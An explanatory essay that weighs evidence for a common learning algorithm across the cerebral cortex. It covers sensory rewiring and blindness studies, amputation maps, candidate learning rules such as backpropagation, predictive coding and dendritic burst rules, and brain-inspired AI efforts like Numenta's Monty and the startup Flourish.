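Researchers can't do the ferret surgery on people, but they can study people born without sight. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that blind people's primary visual cortex became active when they read Braille. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether reading Braille depended on this activity. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil outside the head briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. Stimulating the back of the head doubled blind people's mistakes in reading Braille, compared with pointing the coil at the air.

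Language is a stronger test than touch because it seems less like vision. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of the left visual cortex in people born blind responded more to sentences than to degraded versions that were harder to process. These parts responded to the sounds of words, their meanings and the way they combined, much as ordinary language areas do. Bedny later described human cortical areas at birth as "cognitively pluripotent", meaning each could take on a wide range of unrelated functions.

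Makin and Krakauer dispute this interpretation. They point out that TMS over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than TMS over the part of the touch cortex that represents the reading hand. If the visual cortex were merely helping with touch, they wouldn't expect disrupting it to impair reading more than disrupting the touch cortex. A later experiment found that stimulating the visual cortex also impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the mistakes in reading Braille may not have been problems with touch. TMS can also affect regions connected to the one beneath the coil. Makin and Krakauer also think the experiments on language in V1 have too many other possible explanations.

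The first objection weakens the claim that V1 becomes a second touch area more than it weakens cortical uniformity. If the visual cortex had learned to process language, we would expect disrupting it to interfere with reading in this way. The possibility that TMS affected other regions is a more serious problem.

Makin and Krakauer say that most of the reliable responses to other senses occur in higher visual areas rather than in V1, and that these areas keep their usual specialities. For example, one area that responds when sighted people see parts of the body also responds when blind people recognise body parts by touch or from sounds. Another region distinguishes categories of natural objects, and its pattern of responses to sounds in blind people resembles its response to pictures in sighted people. The region also contains some information about sounds in sighted people, which suggests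 that blindness strengthened an existing input.

Deaf cats show something similar. Cats that are deaf from birth are better than hearing cats at locating lights far out to the side and at detecting movement. According to Makin and Krakauer, researchers cooled parts of the auditory cortex in three deaf cats and three hearing cats, which temporarily disabled those parts. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating lights. Cooling a different auditory area removed their advantage in detecting movement. The hearing cats' vision didn't get worse in either case.

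The experiments don't show whether each area inherits its own method, such as a method for working out where something is, or learns one because of its inherited connections. If an area sends its output to circuits that turn the head, for example, a general learning algorithm there might learn to locate sounds in a hearing cat and lights in a deaf one.

Cooling A1 had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. This doesn't conflict with the results in ferrets, because nobody had redirected fibres from the retina to the cats' auditory thalamus, and a general algorithm can't learn to see without visual input.

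### Does a new use require a new ability?

Makin and Krakauer don't deny that the cortex changes. They deny that an area ever acquires a new kind of function, which they call reorganisation. An area would have to meet three criteria to count:

1. It responds to an input (or, in motor cortex, produces an output) that it didn't have before.
2. It carries out a computation that the area doesn't carry out in a normal animal.
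3. The rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour.

They conclude that none of the famous cases clearly meets all three criteria. In their view, experience strengthens weak inputs that were already present, and the area processes those inputs in ways it already could.

They accept that the rewired ferrets come close. A1 received a new input and developed a map of angles, and the ferrets needed A1 to detect light. But detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, so the behaviour could have depended on a generic ability to detect signals. They note that Sur's group had itself suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense supplies the input.

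On this explanation, A1 doesn't reorganise when it gets visual input, because it already has a general operation that it applies to sight as readily as to sound. This is a limited form of uniformity, and evidence for it supports Hawkins and Byrnes, at least for primary sensory areas, since they think A1 already has the right algorithm for visual input.

The distinction between strengthening old connections and gaining a new ability is also less clear than it sounds. Training an artificial network usually changes only the strengths of its existing connections, but a network that learns to translate French didn't have that ability before training. To show that a blind person's cortex already had an ability, Makin and Krakauer need evidence that the ability itself, and not just the connections, existed before the learning. Their evidence that sighted people's visual cortex contains information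 about sounds partly meets this requirement, but it doesn't show that sighted people use the information.

Makin and Krakauer also cite children as old as 12 who had cataracts from birth. Immediately after surgeons removed the cataracts, the children could see something and were even susceptible to some visual illusions. If another function had completely taken over their visual cortex, it should have taken time for the cortex to process vision again. This is good evidence against a complete takeover, but it doesn't rule out that vision shared the cortex with another function. The children may also have received some light through their cataracts.

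### What happens after an amputation?

The best-known claims of takeover in adults come from the touch cortex. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes how the claimed takeovers grew larger. When Michael Merzenich and his colleagues amputated a monkey's finger, the areas for the neighbouring fingers seemed to spread into the missing finger's area by no more than about 2 millimetres. Tim Pons and colleagues later studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm, and found that a strip of the arm's cortex 10 to 14 millimetres long now responded to touch on the face.

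Makin and Krakauer argue that the usual way of drawing these maps can create the appearance of a takeover. Suppose a patch of cortex responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger, 4 to the thumb and 3 to the middle finger. A map that labels each patch by its strongest input will assign it to the index finger. If the person loses that finger, researchers can test only the others, and the map will assign the patch to the thumb even if its response to the thumb is still 4.

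Researchers numbed people's index fingers with an injection and then mapped which parts of the cortex responded to each finger. The neighbouring fingers seemed to have taken over the index finger's territory. But the researchers got a statistically identical map when they left the index finger out of the data from scans taken before the injection.

This can't be the whole explanation for the monkeys, because over several months some of their neurons changed which patches of skin they responded to. The spread of the face into the arm's territory also seems real. But Makin and Krakauer attribute it to changes in the brainstem, where pathways from the face and hand run close together. When experimenters silenced the brainstem structure that normally passes on signals from the hand, the hand's part of the cortex stopped responding to the face.

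Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, compared three adults with their own earlier scans rather than with other people. They scanned each participant twice before a planned arm amputation and at intervals afterwards, up to five years later in one case. The participants moved their fingers before the operation and tried to move their phantom fingers after it. The maps of the hand stayed much the same, and the map of the lips didn't expand into them.

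The researchers also trained a program on scans taken before the amputation to tell which finger a person was moving, then tested it on scans of phantom finger movements. It was right 90% of the time for one participant after a year and a half, 67% for another after five years and 89% for the third after six months. All three results were well above chance. The participant with the lowest score already had trouble controlling the hand before the amputation.

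Three people are a small sample, but 26 others who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps. Makin is also the senior researcher on this study, so it isn't independent of the critique. But the measurements before amputation make the study much stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons.

Stable maps in adults are weak evidence about whether the cortex has a common algorithm. The participants still tried to move their missing fingers, so the hand area still received signals from the rest of the brain. Its learning rate may also fall with age. A trained artificial network also stays the same when its input stops, however general its learning algorithm is.

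### Replies to the critique

Schone and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think old maps can survive while new responses develop alongside them. They also mention a study that found remapping in children who had lost a limb. That study matters because Makin and Krakauer say the cortex can't take on unrelated functions at any age, but their best evidence from amputation comes from adults.

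Other work suggests that some maps in the adult cortex do move. In *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics*, surgeons moved the tendon of a muscle that bends the elbow to give paralysed patients a hand grip. Over the following months, the muscle's representation in the cortex seemed to shift from the elbow area towards the hand area. The study had few patients. The muscle also still contributed to arm movement, so this is a much smaller change than motor cortex taking on a non-motor function.

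Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014) argued in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization and the parallel development of CI therapy* that reorganisation is important for recovery from injury. CI therapy makes patients practise with a weakened limb. Its success doesn't settle whether reorganisation causes the recovery, since practice could help by strengthening surviving pathways, as Makin and Krakauer suggest.

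They also object that the ferrets' new connections could never arise without surgery. But Hunt et al. (2005), in *Aberrant retinal projections in congenitally deaf mice*, report abnormal connections from the retina in mice that were born deaf. Even if surgery were necessary, the objection would matter more to doctors, who need to know what the brain can do for itself, than to someone building brain-like AI, who wants to know what the tissue can learn when it gets suitable input.

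### Language, reading and recovery from injury

Language areas are in similar places in nearly everyone, usually in the left hemisphere, which may seem strange if the cortex is so flexible. Some children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop normal language despite damage to these areas. Scans show that they use the matching areas on the right, not just any free cortex. Makin and Krakauer point out that these right-hemisphere areas already play some part in language in most people.

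Reading is an example of a skill that uses a similar place in most people's cortex even though they don't inherit a method for it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved an area for reading it, yet readers tend to develop a specialised area in much the same part of the left visual cortex. In 2016, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported that they could predict where this area was in eight-year-olds from the connections in the same children's brains at five, before they could read. The area may therefore form where visual signals about shapes can easily reach language areas. The tissue there might also be especially good at processing fine shapes, though sighted people who learn Braille activate the area when they read with their fingers.

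The limits of recovery are harder to explain under a strong version of uniformity. Most people who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, even though the infant brain is at its most adaptable. Adults who lose language after a stroke also shift some language processing to the right hemisphere, but they recover much less than children do.

In monkeys, recovery seems to depend on areas that already do related work. Two monkeys regained considerable use of a hand about four months after researchers destroyed the hand region of the primary motor cortex. When the researchers later silenced the rest of that cortex, the monkeys didn't get worse, but damage to the premotor areas, which already had representations of the hand, brought the disability back.

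None of this shows that the other areas run different algorithms. A stroke often destroys long fibres as well as cortex, and healthy tissue elsewhere may lack the connections to do the lost job. That tissue also already has other functions. But defenders of uniformity can't cite remarkable recoveries as evidence while dismissing every poor one as a wiring problem.

### Which version of uniformity do these results support?

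The results support the claim that different primary sensory areas learn in similar enough ways to handle one another's input early in life. The ferret experiments are the best evidence for this, and even their critics explain the findings by operations that these areas share. The results count against the broader claim that any patch of cortex in a living brain can learn any job at any age.

The narrower claim is still useful to someone building brain-like AI. A programmer can connect any two parts of a system, keep the learning rate high and add capacity for a new task without taking it from an old one. The AI would therefore avoid many of the limits that a damaged brain faces, as long as those limits come from wiring, age or competition for space.

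But most of the abilities people want from AI, such as language and planning, depend heavily on areas outside the primary sensory cortex. Makin and Krakauer say it is an open question whether visual input would have had the same effect in the prefrontal cortex, whose circuits differ more from those of V1. If someone sent retinal signals there in a newborn animal, and the animal learned to see with it, uniformity would become much more plausible. Until then, the most relevant evidence is the language-like activity in blind people's visual cortex. If V1 really learns grammar, its algorithm is far more general than vision requires, but Bedny and her critics disagree about whether it does.

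## Has anyone found the cortex's learning algorithm?

Nobody has. The experiments on rewired ferrets show that cortical tissue can learn work it doesn't normally do, but not how its synapses change as it learns. Neuroscientists have several detailed proposals and have recently begun to test the main ideas behind them in living mice. Meanwhile, engineers have built software based on theories of the cortex that neuroscientists haven't yet agreed on.

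### Which synapse should change?

Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, is the standard procedure for credit assignment in artificial networks. It calculates which connections to change and in which direction.

A small example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input *x* is 1. The hidden unit multiplies it by a weight *w*₁ = 1, so the hidden activity *h* is also 1. The output unit multiplies *h* by a weight *w*₂ = 2 and produces 2. If the right answer is 4, the error is 2.

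Backpropagation changes *w*₂ in proportion to the error times the activity that reached it, 2 × 1 = 2. Any increase in *h* raises the output by *w*₂ times as much, so the change in *w*₁ is proportional to the error times *w*₂ times *x*, 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w*₁ becomes 1.4, *w*₂ becomes 2.2 and the output rises from 2 to 3.08.

In a larger network, the error assigned to hidden unit *j* is

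δⱼ = *f*′(*a*ⱼ) Σₖ *w*ₖⱼ δₖ

where δₖ is the error of unit *k* in the next layer, *w*ₖⱼ is the weight from *j* to *k*, and *f*′(*a*ⱼ) measures how strongly unit *j* responds to a small change in its total input. The program applies this formula layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

The term *w*ₖⱼ is a problem for neurons, which researchers call the weight transport problem. The synapse for *w*₁ is on the hidden neuron, and the one for *w*₂ is on another cell. Spikes travel from the hidden neuron to that cell, but no known signal carries the strength of the second synapse back to the first. The first synapse can't change correctly without it. If *w*₂ were −2, for example, *w*₁ would have to go down instead of up. The cortex has many feedback connections, but they use separate synapses, whose strengths would somehow have to match those of the forward ones.

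Timing is a problem too. Backpropagation sends signals forward, stops, and then sends errors backward. Neurons receive new input all the time, and errors travelling through the same cells would get mixed up with that input.

The brain could avoid both problems by broadcasting one signal, such as a release of dopamine after a success, and strengthening whichever synapses were recently active. But if *n* synapses vary at once, the variation in the others obscures the effect of any one, and learning slows roughly in proportion to *n*. According to MIT, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett considers this inefficient because every synapse gets the same signal.

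Weight transport is less of an obstacle than it first seemed. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed, random weights and found that a network could still learn, because its forward weights gradually came to agree with the random ones. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues showed that this method and several others inspired by biology did far worse than backpropagation on a large set of photographs. Mohamed Akrout and colleagues then let the feedback weights learn as well, and by 2019 their networks nearly matched backpropagation on the same photographs. So a network can learn well with separate feedback connections, but these experiments don't show whether the cortex learns this way.

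### Predictive coding

In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and that the lower area sends back only the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. They trained a model of this kind on natural images. Some of its units responded strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one, as many real neurons in the primary visual cortex do. Long lines are common in natural images, so the higher level could predict the rest of the line, which left little error to send back.

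James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can also assign credit, using only information available at each synapse. In the three-unit chain there are two prediction errors:

ε₁ = *h* − *w*₁*x*  and  ε₂ = *y* − *w*₂*h*

During learning, the right answer fixes the output *y*. The hidden activity then moves in proportion to *w*₂ε₂ − ε₁ until it stops changing, and only after that do the weights change, by

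Δ*w*₁ = *η*ε₁*x*  and  Δ*w*₂ = *η*ε₂*h*

where *η* is the learning rate. With the same numbers as before, one update goes like this:

1. At the start *h* is 1, so ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 4 − 2 = 2.
2. The activity moves by a tenth of *w*₂ε₂ − ε₁, which is 4, so *h* becomes 1.4. The errors are now ε₁ = 0.4 and ε₂ = 1.2.
3. Further steps take *h* to 1.6, 1.7 and 1.75, and it approaches 1.8. There, ε₁ = 0.8 and ε₂ = 0.4, and *h* stops moving because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.
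4. With *η* = 0.1, *w*₁ rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, and *w*₂ rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.072. The next time the input is 1, the output will be about 2.24 instead of 2.

Each weight change depends only on the error on one side of the connection and the activity on the other. *w*₂ still matters in step 2, because ε₂ has to reach the hidden unit through a feedback connection of the same strength. Whittington and Bogacz pointed out that the forward and feedback connections join the same two units, so the same rule changes both by the same amount. The two strengths will stay equal if they start equal, but real synapses would need some way to become equal in the first place.

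Predictive coding changed the two weights in the ratio 1.11 to 1, while backpropagation would have changed them in the ratio 2 to 1. The two methods converge as errors get smaller. If the right answer had been 2.1, the ratio under predictive coding would have been 1.92 to 1. Whittington and Bogacz's network learned to recognise handwritten digits about as well as one trained by backpropagation.

Some evidence suggests that the cortex calculates prediction errors. In 2012, Georg Keller and colleagues reported that some neurons in a mouse's visual cortex fire strongly when the scene suddenly stops moving while the mouse is still running. But a neuron can signal surprise without controlling how any synapse changes. The theory also requires error neurons to be paired with the neurons whose activity they check, and nobody has traced such pairs through the cortex.

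### Settling first, learning second

Bogacz later came to think the difference from backpropagation was an advantage. In 2024, Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues described a kind of learning they called "prospective configuration". The network first settles into the pattern of activity that it should produce after learning, and its weights then change to make that pattern more likely. Predictive coding networks, among others, learn this way.

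Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but it still smells the salmon. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

Suppose one hidden unit drives both expectations and every weight in this small network is 1. The sound should now be 0 and the smell should stay at 1. Backpropagation assigns part of the error to the hidden unit, so it weakens the connection from the river to that unit, which also lowers the expected smell. At a learning rate of 0.1, the expected sound falls from 1 to 0.81 and the expected smell from 1 to 0.90. Under prospective configuration, the hidden activity first settles at ⅔. The smell then exceeds its prediction, so the connection to smell strengthens while the other two weaken. After the update, the expected sound is 0.92 and the expected smell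 is 0.99.

The second network learned less from this one experience, so we compare how much smell was lost for each unit of sound unlearned. Backpropagation lost 0.53 units and prospective configuration lost 0.16. This matters for an animal that meets one thing at a time and must not forget the rest. Song and colleagues reported that their method learned better than backpropagation in several such situations and that it reproduced patterns from experiments on learning in people and animals. But other learning rules might fit the same behaviour. The method is also slow on an ordinary computer, which has to simulate many steps of settling for every example.

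### Using separate parts of the neuron

A pyramidal neuron's basal dendrites are near the cell body, and its apical dendrites reach towards the surface of the cortex. Signals from the senses mostly arrive near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas mostly arrives on the distant apical branches. Several theories therefore propose that a single neuron handles ordinary signals in one part and corrections in another.

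*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) describes a model based on the fact that strong input to the apical dendrites can trigger a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage that makes the cell fire a rapid burst of spikes. The model compares the plateau potentials that occur while the network produces its own answer with those that occur while its output is being nudged toward the right answer. The difference gives each neuron its own correction. The feedback synapses don't need to copy the forward ones, but the model still needs two separate periods to make the comparison.

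Inhibitory neurons could make the comparison continuously instead. In the more recent *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, the error in each dendrite is the excitation from above minus the inhibition from nearby cells:

*e* = excitation − inhibition, and Δ*w* = *ηex* in its simplest form

where *x* is the activity arriving at the synapse. If the inhibition has learned to cancel the usual feedback, only unexpected feedback is left to change the weights. In *Somatodendritic consistency check for temporal feature segmentation* there is a short account of a similar model by Sacramento and colleagues, which takes its error signal from the mismatch between top-down predictions and incoming sensory signals.

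Bursts offer a way to send corrections on to other cells. Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a synapse changes according to

Δ*w* = *η*(*B* − *P̄E*)*x*

where *E* counts the times the neuron fires, whether with one spike or a burst, *B* counts the bursts, and *P̄* is the recent average share of bursts. Suppose a neuron usually produces bursts 20% of the time. If it fires ten times, we expect two bursts. If feedback raises the number to four, *B* − *P̄E* is 2 and the active synapses strengthen. If there is only one burst, it is −1 and they weaken. The total number of firings can carry the ordinary signal while the share of bursts carries the correction.

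*Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) develops this idea into a theory of continuous learning that can handle complex image recognition and tasks with rewards. It also predicts that inhibitory neurons limit how varied the corrections can be, so neighbouring cells might share some of their error signals, which experimenters could look for.

All these theories agree that neurons get individual corrections, but they disagree about where the corrections are calculated. Predictive coding in its usual form has separate neurons calculate them, while the dendritic theories place the calculation in the branches of the neuron being corrected. Hawkins's group doubts that neurons get individual corrections at all. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) say that attempts to find backpropagation in the brain conflict with several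 facts of neurobiology, and that the established mechanism is Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

### What do synapses do in living mice?

Since at least 2009, researchers have watched individual spines, the tiny bumps that hold most excitatory synapses, appear and disappear in the living cortex as mice learned new movements. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked both when synapses were active and how they changed in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement, to find what determines which synapses strengthen. In pyramidal neurons of layers 2 and 3, synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active at the same time as neighbouring synapses, while those on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they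 had been active when the neuron itself fired. When the researchers blocked the neuron's spikes, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical ones were unaffected.

So a single neuron follows at least two rules. This is only weak evidence against a common cortical algorithm, since one algorithm can contain two rules and every area might use the same pair. It does count against theories that apply one formula to every synapse. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* quotes Takaki Komiyama as saying that the discovery fundamentally changes our understanding of credit assignment. That seems premature, because both rules depend on which things are active together, and neither takes into account whether the movement succeeded. The neurons must get that information in some other way, perhaps through the feedback that reaches the apical branches.

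Harnett's laboratory at MIT looked for the missing information. Researchers usually don't know what a given neuron contributes to a mouse's behaviour, so they can't say what the right correction would be. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by setting each neuron's contribution themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse to a pattern of stripes on a screen. Activity in one group, P+, turned the stripes towards a target angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other group, P−, turned them away. The neurons were in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation and memory.

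The two groups were mixed in the same patch of tissue. As the stripes approached the target, signals in the dendrites of P+ cells became stronger relative to those in their cell bodies, and signals in the dendrites of P− cells became weaker. When the stripes moved away, the pattern reversed. If the cortex simply broadcast "better" or "worse", dendrites in both groups should have reacted alike. The opposite responses appeared in all six mice, and they remained when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations.

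The researchers then used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn the task. The results appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and Harnett told MIT that they were the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the cortex does more than broadcast rewards, but the individual signals are faint. The researchers could reliably predict dendritic signals from the surrounding cells for only about a fifth of the 466 neurons. Even for those, a program distinguished strengthened signals from weakened ones with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Using the dendritic signals of the whole recorded population, the program distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy.

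Switching on the inhibitory cells also made the layer 5 neurons less active overall, so the mice could have failed for other reasons. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the dendritic signals may partly reflect the neurons' moment-to-moment processing rather than instructions to change synapses. They also don't know whether the signals come from higher areas, from chemicals such as dopamine or from the local circuit.

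The signals depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking, which doesn't fit the textbook theories. Backpropagation uses the error itself, and the errors in Whittington and Bogacz's equations also measure the size of a mismatch rather than how it is changing. The burst rule is a little closer, because it compares the current share of bursts with a recent average, but its designers didn't derive it to explain these signals.

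Other work supports the general idea that dendrites matter. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound. In the auditory cortex, responses to the sound grew in the uppermost branches of pyramidal neurons but not in the basal ones, and the neurons' output increased as a result. Scheib, Newman and colleagues, in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, recorded from the uppermost branches and the cell bodies of cortical neurons at the same time and found that they carry different information about cues, actions and corrections.

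The hippocampus seems to follow yet another rule. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single plateau potential in a mouse's hippocampus is enough to strengthen synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after it, even if the neurons didn't fire together. Byrnes counts the hippocampus as part of the cortex, so he needs this rule to be a variant of whatever rule the six-layered cortex uses. It might be, since plateau potentials occur in both, but nobody has shown that adjusting a few settings would turn one rule into the other.

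None of these results singles out a candidate. They favour theories with neuron-specific corrections over those with only a broadcast reward, and they fit dendritic theories better than those that treat a neuron as a single point. But they come from motor, retrosplenial and auditory cortex in mice, and each group used a different task and different measurements, often in different layers. To find out whether the cortex has one learning rule, researchers would have to run the same experiment in several areas. Harnett's method suits this well because experimenters can connect the screen to neurons anywhere a microscope can reach.

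Even the right learning rule would be only part of the algorithm, just as backpropagation is only part of what makes a chatbot work. Someone building brain-like AI would also need to know how the cortical circuit uses what it has learned.

### Numenta's first twenty years

When Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005, he wanted to reproduce the cortical circuit in software, and he paid little attention to backpropagation.

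Numenta's early programs learned sequences, in line with *On Intelligence*. The company released its code to the public in 2013 and sold a product called Grok, which monitored computer servers for unusual behaviour, a natural use for a program that predicts what comes next. In Numenta's tests on a benchmark it had designed, the method scored about 70 out of 100, and the best competing method scored almost the same.

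Around 2020, Numenta made ordinary deep networks run faster by copying another feature of the brain, that only a few neurons are active at any time. This had commercial value, but the networks still learned by backpropagation. In 2024 the company launched the Thousand Brains Project, with support from the Gates Foundation, to build software based on Hawkins's newest theory. The project has since become a separate organisation.

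Dileep George, who co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, had a similar experience. He left to start Vicarious in 2010. In 2017 its researchers published a vision program, partly based on the cortex, that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots, after training on very few examples. Vicarious later moved into robotics, and an Alphabet subsidiary bought it in 2022.

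These companies showed that ideas from the cortex can help with particular tasks. Neither produced a learning program that improved steadily across many kinds of task with more data and computing power, which is what we would expect of a good general algorithm.

### Monty and the 77 objects

The Thousand Brains Project's first system is called Monty, after Mountcastle. Its learning modules represent cortical columns, and each receives input from a small patch of an object's surface. A module's model of a mug is a list of 3D points. Each point records a location, the directions in which the surface faces and curves, and features such as colour.

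To recognise an object, a module keeps many hypotheses about what the object is, how it is turned and which part of it the sensor is touching. When the sensor moves, the module shifts the location in every hypothesis by the same amount. It then compares the new observation with the stored points near each new location, and raises or lowers the evidence for that hypothesis. A mismatch in shape can lower the evidence but one in colour can't, because the designers wanted Monty to rely on shape as people do.

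Monty can also choose where to look. If its two best hypotheses are a fork and a spoon, it lines up the two stored models, finds the point where they differ most and moves the sensor there.

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects. During training, it saw each object from 14 angles.

| Test | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
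| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar orientations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is impressive because many of the objects have similar shapes and Monty had never seen any of them in the wrong colour. Adding learning modules that could vote with one another greatly reduced the number of movements Monty needed, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

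The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, which process images. After seeing each object from one angle, Monty identified about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for a transformer that started with random weights. Guessing would give 1.3%. After eight angles, Monty reached 88%. A transformer matched that only when it had already trained on 14 million other images, and it was still much worse at judging orientation.

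Monty also forgot less when the systems learned the objects one after another, without going back to earlier ones. Its accuracy declined only slightly over all 77 objects, while the transformer overwrote what it had learned before. The researchers estimated that training Monty took 528 million times less computation than training the transformer that had learned from 14 million images.

Nearly all of the transformer's computation in that ratio went into its earlier training, which taught it to distinguish more than 21,000 categories and wouldn't need to be repeated for the next task. The memory test also put the transformer at a disadvantage, because engineers can reduce this kind of forgetting by mixing in stored examples. Monty starts a new list of points for every object, so it has little to overwrite. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier model of the same type resisted forgetting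 with a fixed amount of memory, and that Monty ended up with about 4 million stored numbers, while the transformer had 86 million.

A more basic concern is how much the designers gave Monty. It gets exact depth measurements, and its programmers built in three-dimensional coordinates and the rules for rotating them. During training in these experiments, the researchers also told it which object it was looking at and how the object was turned. A newborn gets no such labels, and Monty can in principle learn without them, but the researchers left that for later work.

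Monty's success is little evidence about which learning rule the cortex uses, because Monty mostly avoids the credit assignment problem. It stores each observation at its location and doesn't have to send errors through many layers. If Hawkins is right, the cortex may avoid much of the problem too, and neuroscientists who look for something like backpropagation are looking for the wrong thing. But storing observations works for mugs because we already know the right coordinates for a mug. No one has shown what the coordinates would be for a legal argument, or how a cortical column would find them.

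The tests are very far from general intelligence. Monty recognised single, rigid objects against an empty background. It couldn't yet represent objects that move, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world, and the tests involved no language or planning. The time it takes to recognise something also grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. *The Thousand Brains Project* describes Monty as a simple, first-generation implementation, which is fair. Monty's results are good evidence that reference frames and movement help a machine learn shapes from few examples.

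### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

The largest investment in finding the cortical algorithm was reported on 4 June 2026, when Wired wrote that the startup Flourish had raised $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm. About a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos and the rest from investors including Alphabet's GV and Lux Capital, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). The deal valued the company at $2.5 billion.

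Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier led the development of Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Reardon's previous company, CTRL-Labs, developed the technology behind a Meta wristband that lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. So he has turned neuroscience into a product before, though reading signals at the wrist is a much narrower problem than finding out how the cortex learns.

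Flourish plans to study cortical columns and to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses. It wants to use connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, to design a system called Cortex AI that learns continuously and runs on 50 watts or less. The company estimates that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it hopes to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and it is in talks with a chipmaker.

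The company admits that it has shown nothing so far and hopes to present several models soon, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026). The article also says that Bezos committed his first $50 million after a short presentation over Zoom. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) notes that Reardon is also a venture partner at Lux Capital, so one of the main investors already had a stake in his work. The valuation shows that investors think the project is worth a gamble, but it is very little evidence about the cortex.

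One objection to inferring the cortex's learning rule from a wiring map is that the map shows a brain at one moment, while the rule describes how the brain changes. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't fully explain how the worm behaves or learns.

A map can still provide clues. Sometimes one neuron makes two synapses on the same dendrite of another, so both have been exposed to the same activity. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that such pairs in a rat's hippocampus were nearly identical in size. This suggests that activity sets the strength of a synapse quite precisely. Maps could also help researchers choose between the theories. Predictive coding requires cells that signal errors and connect to the cells they check. The dendritic theories require inhibitory cells that receive the right signals to cancel the expected feedback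 on particular branches. If a detailed map of several areas showed one of these arrangements everywhere and no sign of the other, researchers would have a much better idea of where to look for the algorithm.

Flourish would still have to combine its maps with recordings from animals that are learning. Better maps alone may help people who want to emulate a brain more than they help Flourish find an algorithm.

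### What do two decades without an answer imply?

Researchers' failure to find a simple cortical algorithm should lower our confidence that one exists, and the more likely they were to find it, the more our confidence should fall. Suppose someone in 2005 thought there was a 50% chance that such an algorithm existed, and a 20% chance that researchers would find it within twenty years if it did. After twenty years without success, the 50% should fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. If the chance of finding it had been 70%, the same failure would reduce the 50% to about 23%.

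There are good reasons to prefer the smaller reduction. Numenta was a small company, and its failure counts more against the theories it tried than against theories in general. Most university researchers study one area or one type of cell and have no reason to assemble a complete learning system. From 2012 onwards, backpropagation worked so well that engineers who wanted complete systems had little need for an alternative.

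The data needed to test learning rules were also missing until recently. In 2010, a theorist could propose almost any rule with little risk that an experiment would contradict it. In 2025, Wright and colleagues published recordings of single-synapse activity during learning, and the MICrONS project published its main results. Harnett's group published its evidence of neuron-specific signals in 2026.

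The right rule may even be among the existing candidates. Backpropagation was well known for 25 years before networks that used it clearly outperformed other methods at recognising photographs. Those networks needed more data and faster chips. Someone who judged backpropagation by its results in 2005 would have dismissed it. Predictive coding or a burst rule could be in the same position now, although their supporters can't assume that every weak result is due to a lack of computing power.

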